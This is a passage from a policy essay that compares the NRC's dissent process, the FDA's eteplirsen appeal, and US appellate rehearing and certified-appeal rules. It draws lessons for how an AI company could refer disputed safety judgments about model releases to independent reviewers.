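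The early results are encouraging but limited. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, so they did not test whether a DPO panel could work at that speed. The 2023 directive gave the panel 75 business days for its report and the filer ten to respond to the summary of the issues. To finish the whole case in 21 business days, the NRC will have to shorten or omit some of the steps that made the review independent. Nuclear News mentions no change to who may file or who sits on the panel.

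The agency also has fewer people to put on one. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Many of those who left were senior experts.

### What an AI company could borrow

The right to file a dissent would be the easiest part to copy. The biosecurity specialist could take the dispute to someone outside the biology team, who could not reject it merely because it seemed weak. The specialist could propose one member of the panel, agree on the wording of the question, and receive a written answer. People who give internal feedback on Anthropic's Risk Reports have no such right to a reply.

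A company should not copy the NRC's choice of decision-maker. Under the NRC's rule, the executive in charge of biological testing would decide whether the biological tests were sound. An executive from another part of the company or a board committee would be a better choice.

An AI company may also have difficulty finding three suitable reviewers. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020) went to about 2,800 employees, so the NRC has a large pool of staff from which to pick experts who had no part in the disputed position. An AI company may have only a few people who understand tests for biological weapons, and most of them may have worked on the test in question. The company would probably need outside experts who had signed confidentiality agreements before any dispute began.

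Time is the biggest obstacle. A DPO with a target of 135 business days takes more than six months, and OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in less than three. The delay matters less for a reactor, which runs for decades, because an answer after 14 months still applies to the same machine. An answer that late about an AI model could correct the tests for its successors but would come too late for most of the people who had used it.

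The NRC's new target of 21 business days is more realistic for AI, since it is only slightly longer than OpenAI took to settle Astra's Critical classification. To work that fast, a company would need reviewers it could release from other duties at once. It would also do better to start from non-concurrence than from the DPO, because staff can use non-concurrence before anyone signs the release decision. It would do better still to add the hold that both NRC procedures lack.

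## The US Food and Drug Administration's dispute over eteplirsen

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs can go on sale, also lets its scientists appeal. At the highest level, the appeal mostly concerns how the agency reached its answer, whereas an NRC panel examines the disputed safety question itself. In 2016 a senior FDA official used this procedure to challenge the approval of eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The central question was whether a very small rise in the protein dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients.

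### The evidence

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. Their muscle cells make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle from the strain of contracting. They lose the ability to walk and die young of heart or respiratory failure. Sarepta Therapeutics designed eteplirsen for the roughly 13 percent of patients who have suitable mutations. The drug makes cells skip a section of the dystrophin gene's instructions so that they can produce a shortened but partly working protein. In 2016 the FDA had not yet approved any drug for the disease.

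Sarepta sought accelerated approval, which allows the FDA to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials. For eteplirsen, the surrogate endpoint was the amount of dystrophin in muscle.

The main trial had only 12 patients, according to the FDA's acting chief scientist, Luciana Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*. Eight received the drug and four a placebo for 24 weeks, and then all 12 received the drug. The drug had no measurable effect on how far they could walk in six minutes. A 2013 paper nevertheless reported that about half of the patients' muscle fibres contained dystrophin after 48 weeks. FDA inspectors later found that a single technician had read the faint images on an old monitor, in a room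 that was too bright to work in by midday. When three pathologists reread the images without knowing which treatment each patient had received, most of the increase disappeared.

Sarepta then took new samples after 180 weeks and used a better test. Dystrophin averaged 0.93 percent of the normal level. Even this result was hard to interpret, because few patients still had usable samples from before treatment.

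An advisory committee, which included patient and consumer representatives, met on April 25, 2016. It voted 7 to 3, with 3 abstentions, that the clinical results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. It also voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. For that vote, the FDA had asked in a single question whether well-controlled studies had shown a rise in dystrophin to a level reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Five of the members who voted no thought the studies were not well controlled, which is a different objection from thinking the level too low. Two said the question's wording justified their vote, although the patients' testimony suggested to them that the drug worked. The committee therefore never separately answered whether the level was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which was the question that later went to appeal.

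With its officials still divided, the FDA asked Sarepta for muscle samples from a second, ongoing trial. This time the company could compare samples from the same muscle in the same patients, before treatment and after 48 weeks. In the 12 patients with usable results, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22 to 0.32 percent of the normal level, depending on how one counts values too low to measure. Only one patient had a rise of more than 1 percent of the normal level.

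### Two views of a very small number

Unger (2016) reported in *Agency Scientific Dispute* that the review staff unanimously recommended against approving eteplirsen. Ellis Unger, who directed the office that would normally have made the decision, agreed with them. Janet Woodcock, two levels above him as director of the FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, reached the opposite conclusion.

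By July they had few disagreements left. Both accepted that the disease was serious and had no approved treatment, that dystrophin was the right thing to measure, and that the second trial was well controlled and showed a real increase in dystrophin. But nobody knew how much dystrophin a patient needs to benefit, and the regulations do not define "reasonably likely".

Woodcock's decision memo makes a serious case that very small amounts of dystrophin might matter. Many specialists considered 10 percent of normal the minimum useful level, but Woodcock thought this figure came from an older staining method, which tends to give readings about 10 percentage points higher than the newer test. In the published literature, patients with levels between 3 and 10 percent ranged from severely to mildly affected. Patients with one group of mutations, some of whom naturally make traces of dystrophin,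 keep walking about two years longer than other patients. In the main trial, among patients who could still walk, those with more dystrophin had also declined less on a broad test of movement.

She also argued that a benefit did not have to be dramatic, since another six months of walking would mean a great deal to a child. At the committee meeting she said that regulators work hard to avoid approving a useless drug but often give little thought to the mistake of rejecting a useful one, which mostly harms patients. Some academic specialists went further, arguing that the three-year results alone clearly supported accelerated approval and that four-year results on loss of walking were even more compelling, according to RAPS's *Academic DMD Experts Criticize Errors*.

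Unger replied that Woodcock had not connected an increase of three parts in a thousand to any benefit. Dystrophin is a structural protein, so a trace of it is unlikely to do much. He compared the effect to clearing a thirty-second of an inch from ten inches of snow. He wrote that even being born with that much more dystrophin seemed unlikely to matter, and that adding it later would probably do far less. The correlation with movement was weak evidence because it came from so few patients. Of the five patients who had kept most of their ability on the walking test, two had the highest dystrophin levels, but the other three had almost none.

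Unger also worried about the consequences of approval. He thought families would accept infusions, and the accompanying risk of infection, in return for false hope. He also thought the drug might be promising but given at too low a dose. In monkeys, raising the dose from 40 to 320 milligrams per kilogram had increased its intended effect in thigh muscle more than tenfold, whereas patients in the trials received 30 or 50 milligrams per kilogram. Finally, if an increase this small was enough for approval, he could not see what statistically significant increase would be too small when the next company applied.

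Both officials had to argue from poor evidence. Sarepta's interim chief executive had told the committee not to compare the company's measurements with older published ones. That weakened Woodcock's use of the literature and also the 10 percent benchmark, which Unger offered only in case such comparisons were valid. Unger seems to have had the stronger scientific argument, since the trials had found no clear clinical effect and a possible benefit is not the same as a reasonably likely one. But the two also disagreed about how much uncertainty the FDA should accept when children are dying, which further knowledge of muscle proteins would not have settled.

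### How the dispute left the drug centre

Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016) and the FDA's own memoranda give the main dates.

| 2016 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 25 | Advisory committee votes against approval |
| May 4 | Woodcock tells the reviewers she intends to approve the drug |
| June 27 | Sarepta submits the new dystrophin measurements |
| July 14 | Woodcock completes her decision memo |
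| July 18 | Unger appeals |
| August 8 | The dispute board reports |
| September 16 | The commissioner rules |
| September 19 | The FDA approves eteplirsen |

The drug centre had two formal procedures for scientific disputes. In one, an employee took the disagreement to each manager in turn, up to the centre's director. In the other, a temporary panel reviewed the question and advised the director. The panel typically included a technical expert, someone from a list supplied by the employee and, if possible, an expert from outside the agency.

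Neither procedure suited a dispute with the director herself. The centre's ombudsman concluded that the first did not apply. The second could have taken another 50 business days, and Woodcock would have made the decision again after receiving the panel's advice. She and Unger signed an agreement to skip it. Unger thought a panel would be pointless because Woodcock had already made up her mind. Skipping it saved time but meant that no independent group of scientists examined the question before the appeal left the centre.

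### What the dispute board could review

The appeal went to the Agency Scientific Dispute Process Review Board, a standing committee chaired by Borio whose members included ombudsmen from the FDA's centres. Under the agency's 2009 guide to scientific disputes, the board had to determine whether the centre had followed its own processes, whether Unger had been able to express his concerns at every appropriate level, and whether the centre had considered all the relevant evidence. It could then recommend that the commissioner either send the dispute back to the centre's director or not intervene. It had no authority to decide whether the rise in dystrophin was large enough.

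Unger acknowledged that there had been enough time and opportunity for discussion, and wrote that he was seeking a scientific review rather than a procedural one. The FDA's guide leaves the science to the centres, on the assumption that each will already have formally reviewed it. No such review had taken place in this case. The board observed that Woodcock, who had "resolved the conflict in her own favor", was the only person to have reviewed Unger's objections.

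The board took three weeks and interviewed Unger, Woodcock, the ombudsman and one member of the review team, who asked to remain anonymous. It found that Unger had had an adequate opportunity to present his views and that Woodcock had considered all the relevant evidence, so it recommended against sending the dispute back. It added that sending it back would have been futile.

The board still had concerns about how Woodcock had run the process. She had announced her intention on May 4, before she had seen even drafts of the staff's final reviews. In July, she gave the staff only a couple of days to comment on her draft decision, although it contained arguments that some of them had not seen before. The anonymous reviewer knew the scientific literature well and had criticisms, but kept quiet because the decision seemed final. The board feared that Woodcock's involvement had discouraged scientific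 debate. It credited Unger's opportunity to be heard partly to his own persistence and confidence. That is a weakness in the process, since a less senior scientist might not have had either.

Woodcock told the board that she had been trying to move the staff towards a more reasonable approach to very rare diseases, with which she had much more experience than they did. The board accepted that she had acted with the best of intentions. She also said that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without an approval it could not afford to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. Sarepta's need for money had no bearing on whether dystrophin predicted a benefit, though it may have been a good reason to want the drug approved.

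### What the board said beyond its remit

In the same memo, Borio gave her own opinion as acting chief scientist. She thought the data did not support accelerated approval and that approving the drug could discourage companies from developing better ones. She presented her opinion separately from the board's findings, so readers can tell which conclusions came from the formal review.

The board also urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, either to review the science thoroughly himself or to convene a panel of experts to advise on whether the effect on dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It wanted the panel to include people from other FDA centres, and suggested considering experts from outside the agency. The board thought a panel would be especially useful because of the political pressure on the agency. Unger alone had received 2,792 emails urging approval.

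This proposed panel would have been very close to a referral as defined here. Members who took no part in the original decision would have answered one written question, and Califf would have kept the final say. The question was narrower than the one the advisory committee had voted on, because by then nobody disputed that the drug raised dystrophin.

### How far the commissioner deferred

Califf agreed that the conflict came down to this one question, according to BioCentury's *How much is enough?* (2016). But he did not convene a panel to answer it. In his ruling he chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority to make the decision", Lincoln Daily News reported. Two of his reasons, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, were that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved and that he thought the record contained adequate evidence for Woodcock's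 conclusion.

He judged some matters himself. He considered whether outside pressure had unduly influenced Woodcock and found no basis for thinking so. He was also satisfied that she had based her decision on the science and not on Sarepta's finances, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. But on the scientific question, he asked only whether the evidence could support her answer and did not work out his own.

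There is a good case for this restraint. Califf was a political appointee and, according to Pink Sheet's *Sarepta's Aftermath*, later explained that he did not want someone in that position interfering in drug approvals. If a commissioner can overrule the drug centre on scientific grounds, a later one can use the same power for political reasons. A new panel would also have delayed the decision further, and might have split as the advisory committee had, since no one had the missing data.

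Califf's lack of expertise, however, was a reason to appoint the panel. Experts could have advised him without any political appointee substituting a personal opinion for Woodcock's. Even if they might not have agreed, he would have learned whether scientists with no stake in the dispute found her reasoning plausible. Instead, the board reviewed the process and Califf deferred to Woodcock on the science, so nobody at either level of Unger's appeal decided afresh whether he was right.

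### One question, and the whole approval

The dispute over eteplirsen's effectiveness was unusually easy to separate from the rest of the review. The FDA's reviewers of manufacturing quality and animal studies had recommended approval. Safety data were limited, but Unger wrote that this would probably not have prevented approval of an effective drug for such a serious disease. An appeal body could have accepted all of those judgments without reopening them.

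For the same reason, the answer would have decided whether the FDA could approve the drug. The drug met the last condition for accelerated approval if the rise in dystrophin was reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and otherwise the FDA had to turn it down. Everyone who cared about the approval therefore had a reason to press for a particular answer to what was supposed to be a scientific question.

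Unger had suggested a way to weaken this connection. Sarepta could have supplied the drug before approval through an expanded access programme, charging enough to recover its costs, while a trial compared the existing dose with higher ones. Patients would have had some access while the scientific question stayed open. It is unclear whether this would have worked, because recovering costs might not have kept Sarepta solvent, and Woodcock thought the company needed an approval to raise money. But the appeal procedure did not provide for the proposal, since the commissioner could formally decide only whether to send the dispute back.

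The FDA did not approve the drug while the appeal was open, so in practice the appeal put approval on hold for about two months. On July 28, Duchenne specialists expressed concern about the delay in a letter to Woodcock from UCLA (2016). If the drug worked, the two-month wait harmed patients whose muscles were deteriorating. FDA's *Approval Package* (2016) records the approval on September 19, three days after Califf's ruling.

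### Later drugs and trials

Califf had written that the serious shortcomings of Sarepta's programme should not set a broad precedent for rare diseases. Within a few years, Sarepta applied for approval of golodirsen, a similar drug for patients with different mutations, on the basis of the same surrogate. The FDA refused at first. Unger objected to the surrogate and was also concerned about infections and kidney damage, according to Pink Sheet's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein of the Office of New Drugs granted the appeal but criticised the company for failing to carry out the confirmatory trial of eteplirsen on time.

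That delay matters because Woodcock had relied on later trials to resolve the uncertainty, including further work on eteplirsen and a planned randomised trial of a related drug. Sarepta eventually ran such a trial with two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, and announced in November 2025 that it had missed its main goal. After 96 weeks, the drugs had not produced a statistically significant difference from placebo in how fast patients could climb four steps. This result counts against Woodcock's prediction because both drugs work in the same way as eteplirsen. It doesn't prove that eteplirsen is useless, because eteplirsen treats different mutations and a trial can miss a small benefit.

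The FDA has also overruled its reviewers on another kind of Duchenne treatment, a gene therapy that it approved in 2023 and whose approval it widened in 2024. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposed both decisions, writes that an FDA director overruled the scientific staff each time and that both decisions lacked adequate trial results. The eteplirsen ruling had left a director free to do this, though blaming the ruling for these decisions would go too far.

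### What outsiders could judge

The FDA published Woodcock's and Unger's decision memos, the appeal, Borio's report and Califf's ruling. Endpoints News' opinion piece *Thumbs Up/Thumbs Down* attacked the approval but gave Califf credit for publishing his review along with the objections.

These documents let outsiders check the argument patient by patient. For example, Woodcock wrote that two of the 12 patients in the second trial reached a dystrophin level above 1 percent of normal, while Unger wrote that only one had an increase of more than 1 percent. The published measurements show that both were right, because one patient went from 0.17 to 1.02 percent, an increase of 0.85 percentage points. Anthropic's redactions prevented a comparable check of METR's November report.

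The first set of documents was incomplete. The FDA later released more, including an email in which Unger told Califf he was concerned that Woodcock had decided before reviewing all the relevant evidence, according to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*. The board had found in August that she had considered all of it. Pink Sheet's *Woodcock's 'Bias' In Sarepta Case Made Jenkins Worry About Future Drug Reviews* reports that John Jenkins, the manager between Unger and Woodcock, had written to Califf that he worried about leaving her in charge of the Office of New Drugs when he retired. A reader of only the September documents could have judged the scientific dispute quite well, but would have underestimated how badly it had damaged trust among the people who had to review the next drug.

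## Appeals courts that rehear a single issue

In the US federal appeals courts, a larger group of judges can decide a disputed question afresh. Nobody above Woodcock did this for eteplirsen. The court can also limit the larger group to that one question.

There are 13 of these courts, and each normally decides appeals in panels of three judges. A party that loses before a panel can ask for a rehearing "en banc", by all the court's active judges (those who have not taken semi-retired "senior" status). The advantage of a rehearing is that it can settle what the court as a whole thinks, and later panels have to follow that decision. The full court has no higher rank than the panel and no special expertise, and it usually includes the panel's own members, who can defend their ruling or change their minds.

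### When a full court steps in

Rule 40 of the Supreme Court's *Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure* (2024), in its current form since December 2024, lets a party petition for rehearing by the panel, by the full court, or both. The judges can also order rehearing without a petition. A party seeking rehearing by the full court must claim that the panel's decision conflicts with an earlier decision of the same court, the Supreme Court, or another federal appeals court, or that the case involves a question of exceptional importance. The full court rehears the case only if a majority of its active judges who are not disqualified vote to do so.

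A simple mistake by the panel is not one of the listed grounds for rehearing. The rule directs the full court's time to questions that will come up again, so the court will usually deny a petition about a ruling that affects nobody else, even if the complaint is strong.

Nearly all petitions for en banc rehearing fail. In the year to September 2025, parties filed 2,959 of them in the 12 courts covered by figures from U.S. Courts, the judiciary's website. Those courts decided 42 appeals en banc that year, about one for every 70 petitions and one in 580 of the 24,318 appeals they decided on the merits. The figures leave out the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country and rehears cases en banc even more rarely. When it agreed to rehear *EcoFactor v. Google* in 2024, that was its first en banc case on an ordinary invention patent since 2018, according to *Federal Circuit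 Grants En Banc Rehearing in EcoFactor v. Google* (Crouch, 2024).

Most petitions fail before any vote. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, every active judge receives each petition. Under the rules the Ninth Circuit (2024) adopted, any judge has 21 days to ask the panel whether it recommends a rehearing, then 14 days after the panel replies to call for a vote. One judge can therefore force a vote, but this seldom happens. The court ruled on 730 petitions in 2025, voted on 30 and granted 11, according to the *9th Cir. 2025 Annual Report* (2026) by the law firm Duane Morris. About 96 percent of the petitions failed because no judge called for a vote.

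Daily Journal's *Inside the Ninth Circuit's En Banc Process* lists what has tended to persuade the judges to rehear a case: conflicts between decisions, a suggestion from a member of the panel, the likelihood that the Supreme Court would otherwise take the case, and a panel opinion so broad that it will complicate many later appeals.

Unlike an appeals court, the NRC cannot reject a dissent for being weak, but it receives only a few each year. A court that granted every losing party a rehearing would have little time for other work.

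### Eleven judges instead of 29

The Ninth Circuit has 29 active judgeships, too many for one hearing. All eligible active judges vote on whether to rehear a case, but only the chief judge and ten others then decide it. The clerk draws those ten by lot in front of at least one judge. The court can order a further rehearing by the full court "in appropriate cases".

This leaves as many as 18 judges free for other work each time. Drawing lots also prevents anyone from choosing reviewers who will give a convenient answer, which is a concern when an AI company picks its own reviewers.

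Using only eleven judges saves effort, but they may not represent the other 18. Suppose all 29 would split 17 to 12, with the chief judge among the 17. If the other ten were drawn at random, the smaller camp would have a majority of the eleven about one time in six. If the chief judge were in the smaller camp, it would have a majority about one time in three. An AI company that drew five reviewers from a pool of 20 would run the same kind of risk, so it should treat a narrow vote on a closely divided question with some caution.

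*9th Circuit's En Banc Gets Own Review* (Roemer, 2009) reported that defence lawyers, prosecutors and some of the circuit's own judges thought its eleven-judge panels had gone well beyond the dispute before them in three recent cases and made new law unnecessarily.

An ordinary rehearing order does little to prevent this. When the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear *Moving Oxnard Forward, Inc. v. Lourdes Lopez* (2025), its order sent the whole case to the new panel and vacated the old opinion, which removed its legal force. The circuit's rules do allow an order to name issues that the judges have "isolated for specific attention". The Federal Circuit did something similar in EcoFactor's case.

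### One question about thermostats

EcoFactor owns a patent on smart thermostats. In January 2020 it sued Google over Google's Nest thermostats, and a jury found that Google had infringed the patent and awarded EcoFactor $20,019,300.

The full court considered a dispute over the testimony of David Kennedy, EcoFactor's damages expert. Three other companies, Daikin, Schneider and Johnson Controls, had each paid EcoFactor a lump sum for a licence. Kennedy told the jury that all three had agreed to a particular rate per thermostat, which the public documents give only as "$X", and that Google should pay the same rate. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, a trial judge must exclude an expert's opinion that lacks sufficient facts or a reliable method. Google had tried to keep Kennedy's testimony out, but the judge allowed it without giving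 reasons.

Google appealed on three points, and a Federal Circuit panel ruled against it on all of them in June 2024. The panel split only on damages, two to one. On September 25, the full court agreed to rehear the case. Its order, *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2024), limited the new briefs to whether the trial judge had followed Rule 702 and *Daubert* in allowing Kennedy's testimony "assigning a per-unit royalty rate to the three licenses".

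That is a good question for a referral because it identifies the disputed judgment, the standard for assessing it, the witness, and the part of the testimony that matters. It also makes clear that the court did not want to hear about infringement.

However, the court vacated the panel's whole opinion, so the undisputed rulings were not in force while it considered this one. It reinstated them eight months later.

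| Ruling on appeal | Panel, June 2024 | September 2024 | Full court, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google infringed the patent | Upheld, 3–0 | Vacated | Reinstated |
| Google's challenge to the patent's validity | Not open to appeal, 3–0 | Vacated | Reinstated |
| The jury could hear Kennedy's rate | Upheld, 2–1 | Vacated and sent for new briefs | Reversed, 8–2 |

Vacating everything probably did little practical harm here, since the court never asked for argument on the first two rulings. At an AI company, it could do more harm if a referral automatically suspended every other safety judgment about a model, because staff might not know which safeguards still applied. It would be better to keep the agreed judgments in force unless the wider body's answer affects them.

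### Keeping to the question

Google spent 18 pages of its opening brief on a different weakness in Kennedy's work, whether he had properly separated the value of this patent from the value of everything else in the licences. On December 4 the Federal Circuit ruled in one paragraph that those pages went beyond the rehearing and told EcoFactor not to answer them. A referral will also need someone with the authority to exclude other issues, because people who finally get a hearing from senior reviewers tend to raise all their complaints.

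The court heard argument on March 13, 2025, and ruled on May 21. Chief Judge Kimberly Moore's opinion, which EcoFactor's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) reprints, holds that Kennedy had no adequate basis for his claim about the three companies. The licences described the rate as what EcoFactor believed was reasonable, and two of them added that the lump sum "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty". Kennedy had also relied on EcoFactor's chief executive, who testified that the sums came from multiplying the rate by sales but conceded that nobody at EcoFactor had seen the sales figures. The court could not rule out that Kennedy's testimony had influenced the jury, so it ordered a new trial on damages alone.

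Alan Lourie, who had been in the panel's majority for EcoFactor, voted against the company at the rehearing. His change of vote is one argument for letting the first decision-makers sit with the wider body, although doing so also gives them a chance to entrench their view.

The two dissenters, Jimmie Reyna and Leonard Stark, did not object to reinstating the other rulings. But Reyna argued that the majority had abandoned its own question by treating the licences as contracts and interpreting them itself, although neither side had briefed the case that way. The majority replied in a footnote that the licences were contracts, and that interpreting them was "fairly included" in asking whether Kennedy had a sound basis for his reading.

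The change of approach also changed the standard of review. Appeals courts reverse a trial judge's decision to admit expert testimony only for an abuse of discretion, but they decide the meaning of a contract afresh. By making the case largely about what the licences meant, the majority gave itself much more freedom to disagree with the trial judge.

It can be hard to avoid this sort of drift.

The majority was right that a court can't judge whether an expert misread a licence without reading it. But it held Google to the narrow question while interpreting that question broadly in its own analysis. It also discounted the Johnson licence partly because Johnson's lawsuit had not involved this patent, an issue Reyna considered part of the subject the court had told Google to leave out. At the hypothetical AI company, a panel asked to judge whether the biology team's conclusion was reasonable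 could likewise end up deciding for itself what the test results meant. The terms of reference should state how far the panel should defer to the team on each part of the question.

EcoFactor asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, arguing that it had lost on an issue it never had a chance to address. Bloomberg Law's *Google Keeps Win Over $20 Million Patent Case as Justices Pass* (2025) reports that the court declined on October 20, 2025. Declining to hear a case does not mean that the justices agreed with the ruling.

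EcoFactor had also argued that the judges sitting could not count as the full court because one active judge was suspended. The court rejected this, but an AI company could avoid a similar argument by deciding who is eligible to review before any dispute arises.

### One part of an opinion

In *Williamson v. Citrix*, a 2015 case about a patent on virtual classrooms, the Federal Circuit used its full membership even more sparingly. Patent law lets an inventor describe part of an invention by its function, but the patent then covers only the specific means it discloses for performing that function, and their equivalents. Inventors usually signal this kind of description with the word "means". If the word was missing, courts following earlier decisions applied a "strong" presumption against limiting the patent in this way.

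A panel followed those decisions in 2014 and ruled for the patent's owner. On June 16, 2015, the court withdrew that opinion and issued a new one. According to a footnote in the Federal Circuit's *Richard Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC*, the full court considered and decided only Part II.C.1. The three-judge panel remained responsible for the rest.

In that one part, the full court abandoned the "strong" presumption. Judges would now ask whether a skilled person would understand the patent's words as the name of a definite structure, according to Finnegan's *A Change in What “Means” Means*. The panel then applied the new test to the patent and found some of its claims invalid. The court affirmed part of the trial court's judgment, vacated part and sent the case back, according to *Williamson v. Citrix Online, LLC* (2015), a summary from the law firm Wiley.

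This division of work is efficient because twelve judges settled a rule that would govern many patents, and only three had to apply it to this one. An AI company could handle a dispute over its policy the same way. A board committee might decide whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching a threshold, and the testing team could then apply that answer to the current model and the next one.

This division of work works less well if the first decision-makers resent the answer, because they have some freedom in how they apply it. But they would have to show their reasoning, and a reviewer could check it against the new rule.

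### Asking before the case is over

En banc rehearing comes after a panel has ruled. A certified appeal lets a trial judge send a question to the appeals court while the case is still going on. Normally the parties must wait for a final judgment before they appeal, so the court can end up holding a whole trial based on a legal assumption that turns out to be wrong. Section 1292(b) of title 28 of the US Code provides an exception for civil cases.

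The trial judge must state in writing that an order meets three conditions:

- It involves a controlling question of law, so the answer matters to how the case comes out.
- There is substantial ground for a difference of opinion about the answer.
- An immediate appeal may materially advance the end of the litigation.

A party then has ten days to apply to the appeals court, which can refuse even if the trial judge was right about all three. Both courts therefore have to agree. Few cases reach this stage. In the year to September 2025, the 12 courts in the U.S. Courts figures disposed of 297 applications for early appeals of all kinds, only some of which were certified appeals.

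The second condition is appealing for an AI company because a judge can certify a question without admitting a mistake. The judge only has to accept that a reasonable person could disagree. The head of the biology team might sign a statement like that much more readily than one admitting that the tests were wrong. The third condition would stop people from referring a question whose answer could not change the release or its safeguards.

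Requiring both courts to consent is harder to recommend. It protects the appeals court from too many questions, but it also lets the trial judge block an early appeal by declining to certify. The loser of a lawsuit can usually still appeal at the end, but the biosecurity specialist has no second chance once the model is public. A company would therefore need another route for disputes that the first decision-maker does not want to refer.

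An application does not pause the case unless the trial judge or the appeals court orders a stay. This makes sense because some questions can wait while the parties gather evidence, but others make every further step a waste of money. A company could likewise decide separately whether to refer a question and whether to pause work. It might keep testing the safeguards while reviewers consider the biological threshold, but delay the public launch, which it could not easily reverse.

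### The limits of the question in *Yamaha*

The reviewing court may also answer a question that nobody certified. In 1989, 12-year-old Natalie Calhoun died in Puerto Rico when the Yamaha jet ski she was riding hit an anchored boat. Her parents sued the manufacturer under Pennsylvania law. The trial judge ruled that federal maritime law governed what they could recover, and certified an appeal about which kinds of damages that law allowed.

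The appeals court left the certified question unanswered and took up an earlier one, whether federal maritime law had displaced the state's remedies at all. It concluded that it had not. Yamaha objected that this went beyond the certified question, but the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the appeals court in *Yamaha Motor Corp. v. Calhoun* (1996). It reasoned that Section 1292(b) allows an appeal from an order, so an appeals court can consider any issue fairly included in that order, however the trial judge worded the question. The appeals court cannot review other orders in the case.

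The result seems right. If the appeals court had kept to the certified question, it would have carefully answered a question about damages under a law that did not govern them. A safety panel could face the same problem. Suppose a company asks whether a model scored below the limit on a biology test, and the reviewers find that the test does not measure the dangerous skill. Even an accurate answer about the score would then be of little use.

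But letting reviewers consider any question that must be settled first can also make a narrow review grow, as Reyna complained in EcoFactor's case. The NRC's rule that panels need approval to add an issue is a reasonable compromise. An AI company could let reviewers report that the question rests on a false assumption, and whoever wrote the terms of reference could then decide whether to change them.

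### Where the comparison breaks down

Courts are most useful as a model for disputes about what a policy requires. Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review was close to a question of law. Generalist judges on an appeals court can decide such a question because the answer comes mainly from texts and argument.

Most disputes about a model's abilities are different, because the evidence is still arriving. Appeals courts generally work from the trial record. In EcoFactor's case, the majority would not even consider trial evidence that Kennedy himself had not relied on. EcoFactor pointed to an email in which Johnson Controls wrote that it was "applying the rates", but the majority declined to use it to support his testimony. This restriction is fair to the parties, who need to know what they have to answer, but it could seriously handicap a safety panel. The reviewers of the GPT-4o update would have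 needed a new test for sycophancy, and a panel confined to the existing file could only have noted that there wasn't one.

When a court finds the record inadequate, it can send the case back for more evidence, as the Federal Circuit did when it ordered a new trial on damages. The rehearing alone took nearly eight months, and more than five years after EcoFactor sued, the parties still had no final damages figure. Money can compensate for some of that delay. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra in 25 days, and even in that time testers learned more about what the model could do.

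A finding about a model may also not last as long as a court's answer. The meaning of a licence signed in 2020 will be the same next year. But a finding that a model falls below a biological threshold may hold only for the tools and prompting methods testers had at the time, and someone may discover a better method the week after the panel reports. Reviewers should therefore date their answer and name the model version and the tests they relied on, so that staff can tell when new evidence has made it out of date.

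## Which questions to refer, and what a referral costs

A wider body can examine only a few disputes closely, so someone has to choose which ones. The NRC, the FDA, the appeals courts and the AI companies use different methods to choose, and each method tends to fail in a different way.

### Who asks and who selects

| Selection rule | Example | Who can stop a question | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
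| Right to file | NRC staff dissent | Screeners, on limited grounds | Floods of requests, tactical dissent |
| Vote of the wider body | Rehearing by a full appeals court | Most of the judges | Neglect of mistakes that affect only one case |
| Consent of both levels | Certified appeal | Either court | Buried disputes |
| Executive's discretion | The panel the FDA's commissioner could have convened | The executive | Buried disputes, referral for cover |
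| Automatic trigger | Mandatory outside review of some Anthropic Risk Reports | Whoever decides whether the trigger applies | Floods, arguments about the trigger |

A right to file is the best protection against buried disputes, because the person who made the disputed judgment cannot refuse the request. Few NRC staff file, so fear of filing is probably a bigger problem than too many filings. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers safeguards for a government project to build AGI, notes that fear of retaliation has often deterred staff from using government dissent channels, and that agencies have occasionally retaliated even though most formally prohibit it. It also distinguishes channels meant to resolve the issue from those that only report a dissent to leaders, who then have little obligation to respond. An employee who expects no answer has little reason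 to risk annoying a manager, so a company with few filings should check which kind of channel it has built.

Tactical dissent means filing in order to delay a launch or win another argument. The NRC's process gives little opportunity for this, since a filing does not suspend the disputed position. If every filing at an AI company automatically held the release, one employee could delay it by several days, whether or not the objection had merit. Screeners would be tempted to guess at motives, which is difficult and irrelevant, because an objection made for bad reasons can still be correct. It is safer to let someone other than the filer decide whether to hold the release.

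The appeals courts protect their judges' time much more strictly, by turning away nearly every petition. They look for questions that will come up again. That is a poor criterion for AI, because one mistaken judgment about one model can affect hundreds of millions of users. But in the Ninth Circuit any judge can force a vote, and a company could copy this rule by letting any member of the wider body take up a request the screener rejected.

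Requiring both levels to consent gives the first decision-maker a veto, so it suits only disputes that this person also wants settled.

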